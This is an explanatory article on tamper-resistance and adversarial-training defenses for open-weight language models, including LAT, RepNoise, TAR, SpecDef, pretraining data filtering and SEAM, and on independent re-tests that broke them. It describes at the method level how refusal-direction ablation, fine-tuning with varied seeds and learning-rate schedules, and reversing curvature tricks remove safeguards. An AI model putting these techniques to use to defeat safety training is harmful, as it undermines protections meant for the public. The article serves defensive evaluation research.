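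Latent adversarial training largely worked in tests on five small models with 40 harmful requests. On Zephyr 7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 40% for R2D2, and training took less than 1/299 of the computation. PAIR still had high success rates against two of the other models. A second variant of the training made Phi-3 resist every attack tested. Repeating the training on Gemma 2B without perturbations did not improve robustness, which is good evidence that the perturbations mattered and not just the extra training.

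Xhonneux and colleagues also found that their models tended to refuse blunt commands and accept the same requests in politer wording, whether or not the requests were harmful. Most of their training requests were blunt commands. The model trained with R2D2 had the same problem much more severely. A person sees hardly any difference between the two wordings, but training on perturbations around the blunt one had not prepared the models for the polite one, which shows how far a bound on embeddings can be from covering the inputs people actually use.

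Later results are mixed. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why embedding perturbations can help against text attacks, but it analyzes a much simpler model, with linear attention and a linear embedding. *SecPO* (2026) tried six versions of embedding training as a defense against prompt injection in Llama 3.1 8B. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after ordinary training on fixed text examples, so the perturbations didn't help. Other researchers add text attacks to the training instead of relying on embedding perturbations to protect against them. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, MixAT, as running about as fast as embedding training alone.

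### Attacks through hidden layers and weights

Researchers had already broken image defenses by attacking their hidden layers. In *LAFEAT* (2021), Yu, Gao and Xu examined seven defended classifiers that had seemed to resist projected gradient descent. They attached a small classifier to an intermediate layer and altered the pixels, within the usual limit, to make that classifier fail. The altered images often fooled the whole network too. The defenses had kept the final output stable under the standard attack, but small pixel changes could still alter the hidden features a great deal, and the errors spread through the later layers. The full LAFEAT attack combines this approach with other known techniques.

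The seven defenses LAFEAT was tested on did not include LAT, so its results don't refute LAT. They do show that stability at one point in a network, measured with one attack, doesn't guarantee stability elsewhere. LAT on a language model typically protects one layer or a few against perturbations of limited size.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested a different change to the activations. In many chat models, a single direction largely separates activations that lead to refusal from those that don't. If r is the unit vector in this direction, the attack replaces each activation x with x − (r·x)r, at every layer and every position. This removes the component along r, however large it is, whereas LAT's training perturbed a single layer within a fixed bound.

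Abbas and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 2 7B on 520 harmful requests, attacking each model with its own direction. The model with embedding training still refused 38.1% of requests, compared with 20.4% for the original chat model and 16.9% for the LAT model. They call LAT notably worse than the original, but that difference is 3.5 points and the two confidence intervals overlap, whereas the advantage of embedding training is much clearer.

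They had expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions, but two directions accounted for 74% of the variation between activations on harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training. The direction taken from the LAT model was also the most effective for attacking all three models. The LAT model resisted a direction taken from the original model slightly better than the original did, so a static attack would have given a more favorable result than an adaptive one. These results are for untargeted LAT, and Casper and colleagues had never claimed protection against people who edit activations, which anyone who downloads a model's weights can do. "Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses" (2024) reported that defenses that monitor activations, instead of training the model against perturbations, can miss harmful behavior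 because the activations look harmless.

Che and colleagues tested whether LAT strengthens unlearning and got results that conflict with the earlier ones. Three of them had worked on the targeted version of LAT, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad. They trained Llama 3 8B to forget hazardous biology with RMU alone and with RMU plus LAT, then tried five attacks through text and six that changed activations or weights. The figures are accuracies on a multiple-choice test, where lower is better and guessing scores 25%.

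| Model | Before attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |

LAT made all three results worse. Tampering restored about 70% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 84% for RMU with LAT, the reverse of what Sheshadri and colleagues had found on Zephyr. The fine-tuning attacks were still small, using at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The two studies used different models and attacks, and Che and colleagues report only one checkpoint per method, chosen for its balance between forgetting and general ability. LAT is also sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might have changed which method did better. Che and colleagues also tampered with refusal-trained models, including some from Sheshadri and colleagues, and found every refusal method vulnerable.

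## How does tamper-resistant training work, and what did re-tests find?

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for changes to its activations, but someone who downloads the model can also change its weights. A few steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples usually undo ordinary refusal training. Tamper-resistant training aims to prevent this, which is hard because the defender can't monitor, update or withdraw the model after releasing the weights.

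### RepNoise replaces harmful activations with noise

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defense called RepNoise. In its threat model, the attacker has the weights and fine-tunes the model on harmful questions and answers. The attack succeeds if it pushes the model's harmfulness above a threshold the defender chose. The defense works if reaching that threshold takes more training than the attacker can do. The defended model must also stay useful, and users must still be able to fine-tune it for harmless tasks.

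The simplest approach is to train the model to predict harmful answers badly. Rosati and colleagues found that this mainly affects the last layers. The earlier layers keep the information that a harmful answer needs, so an attacker recovers the behavior quickly. RepNoise therefore adds a term that acts on the activations, and training minimizes

L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful.

L_harmless is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. L_harmful is the same loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training raise it. The constants α and β set the balance. The new term is

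L_noise = KL( p(z | x) ‖ N(0, I) ),

where z is the activation for a harmful text x and N(0, I) is standard Gaussian noise. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. (In practice, Rosati and colleagues use a substitute that is easier to estimate from samples.)

Suppose two harmful questions produce the activations (3, 1) and (−2, 4) at some layer. The later layers can distinguish the questions and answer each one. If both questions instead produce random draws from the same distribution, the activation no longer indicates which question was asked, and retraining the later layers can't recover that information. The attacker has to repair the earlier layers too, so RepNoise adds noise at every layer. When Rosati and colleagues left roughly the first ten layers out of the defense training, the protection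 disappeared.

The RepNoise paper reports six attacks on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, using 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples and three learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). An automatic classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The attacks raised the undefended model's average score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the defended model stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Without the noise term, the score reached 0.77. Extra refusal training before the attack didn't help. RepNoise hardly changed general ability, lowering accuracy on MMLU from 46% to 45%.

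Rosati and colleagues reported that an attacker could still defeat RepNoise with more data or higher learning rates, and that the defense failed when the attacker's harmful examples came from a different dataset than the defender's. They left adaptive attacks to future work.

### TAR simulates the attacker during training

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which is mainly meant to suppress knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The paper measures this knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, but don't ask for the dangerous knowledge directly. Random guessing scores 25%.

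TAR begins by scrambling the model's activations on the dangerous subject. Unlike RMU, which uses a single random direction, TAR's first stage, Random Mapping, gives each token its own fixed random vector r and minimizes

1 − |cos(h(x), r(x))|,

where h(x) is the activation on a dangerous text x. A second term preserves predictions on harmless text. Random Mapping lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6% on average.

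The second stage is adversarial training in which the simulated attacker changes the weights. It solves

min_θ λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and E for the average over several kinds of attack. L_retain keeps predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. In an inner loop, the computer fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In an outer loop, it adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the safeguard still works after it. The outer loop runs 750 times, each time against new simulated attacks.

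Calculating exactly how each original weight influences the outcome of 64 training steps would take too much computation. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 2 to 5, and at 5 the loss rises by 4 per unit increase in the weight. With a step size of 0.1, the outer loop lowers the original weight by 0.4, from 2 to 1.6, on the assumption that the attack would still add 3. Latent adversarial training makes a similar simplification when it holds the perturbation δ fixed. Researchers call this kind of nested training meta-learning. They normally use it to find weights from which a model can learn a new task quickly, but TAR uses it to make the model learn one particular task badly.

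The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An obvious candidate is the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, but with that objective the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps and then let it fall. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead maximizes the entropy of the model's predictions after the attack,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. Entropy is highest when the model considers all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary equally likely, which gives log 128,256, or about 11.8. With this objective, the attacker's loss stayed high throughout the simulated attacks.

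In the first release, Tamirisa and colleagues tested against 28 attacks and claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The revised version covers up to 26 attacks of 500 steps each. The table gives the revised version's accuracies on WMDP, and "after" means the average over all the attacks.

| Subject | Undefended | RMU, before | RMU, after | TAR, before | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
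| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It did less well at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning on harmful conversations, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training. In the same experiment, the success rate against circuit breakers rose from 1.4% to 84.8%. The rate against RepNoise reached 74.5%, but that test used the older Llama 2, so the figure is only roughly comparable.

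The team looked for attacks that would break its own defense, and one that combined harmless and dangerous material got through early versions. After the team added a similar attack to the inner loop, biology accuracy following the original attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. This shows that developers can repair a known weakness, but TAR's resistance depends on which attacks are used in training.

### The same attacks with the data in a different order

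Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested both defenses in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The team, from Princeton and Google, included Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break many of the image defenses. They summarize the RepNoise claim as saying that the model refuses over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. This is a loose summary, because the original figures are average classifier scores.

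The re-testers attacked the models that the defenders had released, so they couldn't have weakened the defenses by rebuilding them badly. They consulted both teams and mostly stayed within the original threat models, which allowed fine-tuning but no other changes to the weights. For TAR, they tested the biology models. At the inventors' request, they mainly report results for a corrected second version.

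Fine-tuning results usually vary between runs because the software shuffles the training examples into an order determined by a number called the random seed. The original RepNoise code had shuffling switched off, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues switched it on, otherwise kept the original code, data and settings, and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one under the same attack.

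TAR had the same problem. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three attacks in this comparison failed completely and that the third restored biology accuracy only to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different seeds, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the original Llama 3's accuracy. The published figures were within the range of the new results, so they were accurate as results of single runs.

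A single run can't establish the worst case. Suppose an attack succeeds with one random order in three. A tester who tries one order will report that the defense held two times in three, while an attacker who tries five has an 87% chance of at least one success. The attacker can measure the result of each run and keep the best model, and the defender has no control over the seeds. Repeating the attack also helps more than repeating jailbreak prompts, because one successful fine-tuning run gives the attacker a model they can use for any number of requests and copy for other people.

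Averaging over several seeds can hide a successful attack. If four runs leave the model at 25% and one restores it to 65%, the average is 33%. The defense appears to have worked, but the attacker can use the 65% model. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the defense's worst result over several seeds.

### Trainers and training settings

Qi and colleagues next replaced the defenses' custom fine-tuning code with a widely used standard trainer from Hugging Face and repeated the attacks. The attacks now worked consistently against RepNoise, making the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. Against TAR, they became generally more stable and more successful.

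The custom RepNoise code also contained errors. One made the attack train the model to predict padding, the meaningless filler that brings texts to equal length, along with the harmful answers, which may have weakened the attack. Of the test questions, 75.3% also appeared in the data used for defense training and the attacks. This overlap would normally help both the attacker and the defender, so its net effect isn't obvious. Qi and colleagues built new datasets without overlap and again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

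They then varied the settings of the attacks on TAR. One of the original attacks had succeeded in only some runs. When they changed just how the learning rate rose and fell during training, it succeeded consistently, with almost the same amount of computation.

Qi and colleagues found this variation by asking why the original attacks sometimes failed. Fine-tuning the TAR model produced extremely large gradients in the first few steps, and the attacker's loss rose sharply. They suspect that the resulting weight changes damaged the model so badly that it couldn't recover. When they chose settings that kept the first steps stable, the loss fell smoothly to zero. Much of TAR's resistance therefore seems to have come from disrupting the attacker's optimizer, while fine-tuning could still reach weights that let the model answer the questions. Athalye and colleagues had found the same weakness in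 image defenses with exploding gradients. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen entropy as their objective because the alternative disrupted only the first few steps, yet the released model's resistance still depended heavily on disrupting those steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues also report that whenever an attack failed to recover the dangerous knowledge, the attacked model did badly on harmless subjects too. They argue that this is the attacker's problem. But a low score on the biology questions after an attack may then come from general damage to the model, which a more careful attacker could avoid.

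The original results had already shown that fine-tuning only low-rank adapters, as in the training of circuit breakers, largely broke TAR. This common method, which needs little compute, accounted for only 2 of the 28 attacks. Another 18 used the same dataset with different settings, and the main table gave the mean of all 28. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two restored it to 65%, the mean would be about 28%, hardly above guessing, but an attacker would choose one of the two that worked. Qi and colleagues accept that average performance can be useful, but argue that a security claim should emphasize the worst case.

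### A different prompt, and side effects

The remaining problems appeared without any fine-tuning. The standard WMDP test gives the model a plain question and checks which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as the next token. On this test, the first released TAR model scored 24.0%, about the same as guessing. Adding the usual start-of-text marker raised its score to 39.8%, but raised the undefended model's only from 71.1% to 73.2%.

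Qi and colleagues also put the questions in Llama 3's normal chat format. The model wrote out its answers in sentences, so they had people and another language model, GPT-4o, identify the chosen option. Accuracy was above 45% by either count. The safeguard had made the model worse at producing the right letter in one format, but the model had retained more biology knowledge than the standard test suggested.

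The TAR team traced this to a mistake in the training data. The harmless text the model was supposed to remember contained a lot of the biology it was supposed to forget. They removed this material and trained the second version, which stayed near 25% in every format. However, the new model was much worse at ordinary biology. It often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with strings of unrelated words and symbols. Qi and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts a text poorly. On 100 harmless biology questions, average perplexity was 3.8 for the original Llama 3, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second.

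The original evaluation of TAR's knowledge safeguard measured general ability only with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The re-test used more kinds of tasks. The table compares the second TAR model with the undefended one.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
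| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Truthful, informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

These figures favor TAR, because Qi and colleagues tried two prompt formats and kept the better result for each test. The MMLU score fell by about a sixth, which might be acceptable in exchange for a real safeguard, but the near-total failure in mathematics is harder to accept. Many of the answers were gibberish, so the model may not have forgotten arithmetic, but a user would notice little difference. The last two rows show that the model also became more willing to answer harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the training had partly erased Llama 3's original refusal training.

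### Removed or hidden knowledge

Rosati and colleagues described RepNoise as removing information about harmful representations, and Tamirisa and colleagues described their safeguard as unlearning. If the knowledge is gone, an attacker has to find dangerous material and teach it to the model again, but if it is only hidden, almost any change that disturbs the safeguard may bring it back.

To test whether a model has really lost knowledge, Qi and colleagues propose fine-tuning it on data that doesn't contain that knowledge. If the knowledge returns, it must have been in the weights all along. They tested RepNoise with two sets of 100 examples, neither of which included harmful questions. One set consisted of ordinary instructions, and the other taught the model to be obedient. Fine-tuning on either set largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues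 had reported that RepNoise could mitigate attacks of this kind, but in different experiments.

For TAR, Qi and colleagues trained the model on harmless text covering knowledge the defense was supposed to preserve, and biology accuracy again largely recovered. This evidence is somewhat weaker because much of that text was about biology and WMDP tests related expert knowledge, so the model could have relearned some answers from it. But relearning seems unlikely to explain most of the recovery, since the model came close to its original score.

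If accuracy returns in this test, the knowledge was hidden, but if it doesn't, a better attack might still recover it. Rosati and colleagues had relied on weaker evidence. They trained linear classifiers to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones by their activations, and these classifiers did worse on the defended model. That shows only that the information had become harder for a linear classifier to read. A neural network can use information that a linear classifier can't find, and fine-tuning can make it accessible again.

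### The reply from TAR's inventors, and a comparison with safes

Tamirisa and colleagues corrected their work in response. They cleaned the training data and found out why random seeds had made so little difference in their own tests. Part of the data-loading software had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one, so the test attacks used only data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. After fixing this, they confirmed that results after 1,000 steps vary from seed to seed.

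They still maintain that TAR reliably resists 500 steps in nearly all of their attacks. In the revised paper, they therefore claim resistance to hundreds of steps, down from thousands in the first release. They also repeat every attack with three seeds and acknowledge that TAR's resistance to fine-tuning with adapters varies. The re-test doesn't settle the narrower claim, since the published attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps. But the revised results are averages over seeds and attacks, so they don't show how well TAR withstands the strongest attack within 500 steps.

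Both teams deserve credit for making the re-test possible. They released their models and code, and Qi and colleagues chose these two defenses because the teams had stated what the attacker could do and what would count as failure. Some of the original attacks on TAR still fail in some runs, so the defense may slow down an unskilled attacker. Qi and colleagues explicitly don't rule out that such methods make attacks harder in some cases, or that later versions could do better.

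They suggest that defenders follow the example of companies that certify safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer can decide whether that is enough. A similar rating for a language model would specify the kinds of fine-tuning and the amount of computation an attacker may use, and testers would search thoroughly for the best attack within those limits.

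The comparison with safes helps in wording claims, but it makes a short rating sound more valuable than it is. Fifteen minutes can be enough for a safe because an alarm may bring the police. No one interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model, and whoever breaks the safeguard can publish the result. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can take back released weights and that attackers may eventually get around any such defense. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers may not need to fine-tune to get around safeguards of this type.

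## What happens when the attacker trains longer, or does not train at all?

The published attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 training steps, and TAR's inventors now claim that it resists 500. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep training beyond either number until the safeguard fails, or look for a way around it that involves no training.

### The same attack, continued for three epochs

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defenses against longer training. They kept the attack simple and varied mainly its length, so that a defense's failure could not be attributed to a cleverer method. The attack fine-tunes a chat model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset, making three passes (epochs) over the data in 3,375 steps. Carlini and colleagues recommended a similar check for image classifiers in 2019, advising testers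 to double the number of attack steps and see whether the success rate still rises.

| Defense | What its training does |
|---|---|
| Vaccine | Teaches refusals while perturbing the activations |
| VAA | Teaches refusals while perturbing the weights, with extra attention to the examples the model handles worst |
| SAM-unlearning | Makes harmful answers less likely while perturbing the weights |
| Booster | Simulates one harmful training step and penalizes the progress it makes |
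| CTRAP | Simulates one harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to print an error symbol on ordinary text |
| SDD | Teaches fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests |

The first four defenses aim to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. CTRAP and SDD aim for self-destruction, so that harmful training ruins the model's general ability. Both aims make sense because the attacker wants a model that is harmful and still capable. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for such attacks, likewise counts tampering as successful only if the model largely keeps its abilities.

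Zloczower and colleagues applied each defense to four open-weight chat models of seven or eight billion parameters and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. They also attacked the four undefended models the same way. At 21 points along each run, an automatic judge scored the model's answers to 1,000 harmful requests from 0 (useless to the person asking) to 1 (fully useful).

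All 72 runs made the model more harmful, raising its score by 0.372 on average. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so comparing defended models with undefended ones is more useful than counting the runs that increased harmfulness. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defenses made practically no difference after three epochs. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

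Other runs had more mixed results. On Llama 2, the attack on Vaccine raised harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393, and average accuracy on four tests of general ability also rose, from 45.1% to 53.7%. The attack on CTRAP with Zephyr raised harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521, but accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.1%. The attacker did poorly against VAA on Qwen3, where accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing, and harmfulness peaked at 0.363 but ended at 0.241.

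VAA on Zephyr was the only clear success, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.069 at any learning rate. However, this model scored 42.5% for general ability before any attack, compared with 66.4% for ordinary Zephyr, so the defense had already caused much of the loss of ability that a defender would want an attack to cause.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single random seed, although re-tests of TAR and RepNoise had shown how much the seed can affect the results. They also built the defended models themselves, mostly with the original code, and adapted SAM-unlearning from forgetting biology to forgetting harmful answers, so the defenses' inventors might have produced stronger versions. They tested six defenses, but not TAR or RepNoise. Three epochs is also a short attack, and VAA on Zephyr might still fail under a longer one.

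### Why training might outrun a defense

To explain the results, Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defenses and sorted their training formulas into four templates. The commonest resembles adversarial training on images:

min_θ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L_align(θ + δ) + λ · L_c(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, or for the activations in some versions. L_align is low when the model is both safe and useful, L_c is low when it does well on ordinary tasks, and λ sets the balance. Δ is the set of perturbations that the defender decided to cover. Another template replaces the perturbation with a simulated attack of fixed length, which is one step for Booster and 64 for TAR. The other two templates remove information from the activations on harmful text, as RepNoise does, or tie harmful learning to a loss of general ability.

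Each template assumes a limited attacker, but nothing enforces that limit after the release. Suppose training has made a model safe at every set of weights within a distance of 1 from the released ones, and each step of the attack moves the weights by 0.01 in roughly the same direction. After about 100 steps, the model leaves the protected region. The formula's guarantee no longer applies there, but the model may still be safe, just as an image classifier can still be right about a picture outside its certified radius. Only an experiment can show what happens beyond the boundary, and for these six defenses harmful behavior usually came back.

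This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly because it tracked harmfulness and ability, not when a model left its protected region. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, after about as much training as in the undefended model. Either the protected regions were very small or the protection was weak even inside them. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the defenses mostly delay an attack, but these curves suggest the delay was often short.

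### Making the attacker's training slow

A long enough delay could still be useful. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied how far a defender can slow fine-tuning. Domenic Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise.

Training speed depends on how sharply the loss curves. For a single weight w with loss ½cw², where c is the curvature, the gradient is cw, so a training step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηc. If c is 1, a step size of 1 reaches the minimum at once. If c is 10,000, the same step size multiplies w by −9,999 and the loss explodes. A step size of 0.0001 would bring this weight to its minimum in one step, but a second weight with a curvature of 1 would then cover only 0.01% of its remaining distance per step and need almost 7,000 steps to get halfway.

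For the best possible method that uses only gradients, the standard guarantee for a smooth, bowl-shaped loss requires about

√(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε)

steps to bring the loss within ε of its minimum. L is the largest curvature, θ₀ the starting weights and θ* the weights at the minimum. A defender could increase the distance or the curvature. The distance is hard to increase, because a pretrained model already lies close to weights that do well on most tasks. That leaves the curvature, and multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies the number of steps by 100. The loss of a real language model isn't bowl-shaped, so the formula is only a guide.

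Rosati and colleagues' own defense, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing what the model computes. It stretches a few weight matrices by a large factor and inserts layers that shrink the result back. For example, a model that multiplies its input by 2 could instead multiply it by 20,000 and then by 0.0001. The output is the same, but if training raises the second number by 0.001, the model multiplies its input by 22 instead of 2. SpecDef deliberately creates the kind of extreme gradient that Qi and colleagues had found in TAR.

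In Rosati and colleagues' own tests, SpecDef worked well against ordinary fine-tuning. They applied a stretch of 10,000 to a Llama 3.1 model after an unlearning method had suppressed its knowledge of hazardous biology. Fine-tuning wrecked the model within about ten steps at all five learning rates. Three optimizers that account for curvature also failed against SpecDef's strongest settings. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is a main reason for releasing weights.

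Older defenses did much worse in the same comparison. At the lowest learning rate, TAR held biology accuracy to 31% through the end of the test at 510 steps, so a tester who tried only that rate would have reported that TAR had resisted the attack. At the highest rate, accuracy passed 60% after an average of 66 steps. RepNoise lasted 33 steps, circuit breakers lasted 23, and an ordinary Llama 3.1 lasted 10.

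But an attacker who understands SpecDef can undo it. Rosati and colleagues prove that if the strongest stretch in a network of n layers is M, an attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1)·n layers. For example, three layers that each stretch by 100 can replace one that stretches by 1,000,000. If the defender multiplies the stretch by another 100, the attacker needs at most one more layer for each original layer. On a small model of 360 million parameters, a stretch of 100,000 forced the attacker to make the protected model about four times as large, and a stretch of 10 million forced the attacker to make it about ten times as large.

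A second theorem extends this flaw to other defenses that slow training by raising curvature. Under common assumptions about the data and the network, a defender can raise the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices, which an attacker can rewrite. The theorem doesn't rule out a defense that works in another way, for instance because the model lacks the knowledge the attacker wants.

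Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, from security, where somebody is. A customer who fine-tunes a model for ordinary purposes can remove its refusals by accident, and higher curvature could prevent that. The researchers expect it to deter deliberate attackers only if those attackers have little skill or computing power.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

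If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker can't bring it back by disrupting a safeguard. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering such material out of the text they used to train language models from scratch.

They used another language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers related to biological threats. The strong version of their filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. In a weaker version, a text classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

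O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions of WMDP, the multiple-choice test used for TAR. They therefore removed every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strongly filtered one 34.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a second version of the test, the models never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

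They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to biological threats. This is more than twenty times as much text as in the three-epoch attacks. The filtered models resisted it better than models with circuit breakers, with or without latent adversarial training. O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement over such defenses at more than a factor of ten. (They left out TAR, which they considered costly and delicate.)

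The difference was clearest when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. The protection that circuit breakers provided quickly disappeared, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. Qi and colleagues had proposed this kind of test to find out whether a model's knowledge is gone or merely hidden. By that standard, circuit breakers had hidden the hazardous knowledge that filtering had kept out of the other models.

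The strongly filtered model did less well when Rosati and colleagues re-tested it. At their highest learning rate, it passed 60% on biology questions after about 126 steps, roughly twice as many as TAR needed. At a lower rate, it still scored 48% after 510 steps. This doesn't directly contradict the 10,000-step result. The same training raised the ordinary Llama 3.1 from 48% to over 60% in ten steps, so some of the gain may come from getting better at this type of question. O'Brien and colleagues suspected a similar effect when attacks on activations raised multiple-choice scores but failed when the model couldn't compare the options. Still, the number of steps a model withstands is hard to interpret without knowing the learning rate and the test used.

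O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a lot of training. Their attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They suggest the real obstacle may be getting good training material. The fairly harmless WMDP datasets and questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect. But they acknowledge nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

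Filtering also works better for some harms than others. Two other teams had filtered toxic or generally harmful text, and their models sometimes became easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts, which appear in a small share of its documents, but not from becoming willing to insult people or obey harmful requests, which takes no special knowledge. They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This seemed to slow the attack slightly but often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

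Filtering has a weakness that an attacker can exploit without training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question together with the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well. They lacked the facts but could use them when given the text, and a filtered model connected to a search engine could do the same with the pages it finds. The researchers point out that this matters less if the attacker could read the same pages.

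Circuit breakers were more useful here because they impaired the model's use of biology text even when that text contained the answer. Combining them with filtering gave the best protection against the attacks tried separately. But no defense or combination held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

### SEAM and attacks without training

Slowing down training doesn't protect a model from an attacker who doesn't train it. SpecDef, for example, doesn't change the model's outputs, so a jailbreak that worked before still works. Kuo and colleagues examined this gap in TAR and in SEAM, a newer defense that Yuhui Wang and colleagues designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire.

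SEAM's central term compares two gradients:

L_SD = cos(g_h, g_b),

where g_h is the gradient of the prediction loss on harmful answers and g_b is the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. Training makes this cosine as low as possible, so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. Two further terms make harmful answers less likely and preserve refusals.

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_h = (2, 1) and g_b = (−1, −2). The cosine between these gradients is −0.8. An attacker who takes a step of size 0.1 against g_h changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). The loss on harmful answers falls by about 0.5, but the loss on ordinary text rises by about 0.4. If this continues over many steps, the attacker gets a model that complies with harmful requests but can no longer give useful answers.

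The trap works only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient. Kuo and colleagues used two attacks that don't follow it. One removes the refusal direction, as Abbas and colleagues had done to test latent adversarial training, and the other supplies a compliant start to the answer. Kuo and colleagues tested an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and versions with each defense on BeaverTails, HarmBench and AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates before and after removing the refusal direction.

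| Requests | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | SEAM, before | SEAM, after | TAR, before | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7% | 97% | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% or 77% |
| AdvBench | 5% | 97% | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% or 68% |
| BeaverTails | 13% | 85% | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |

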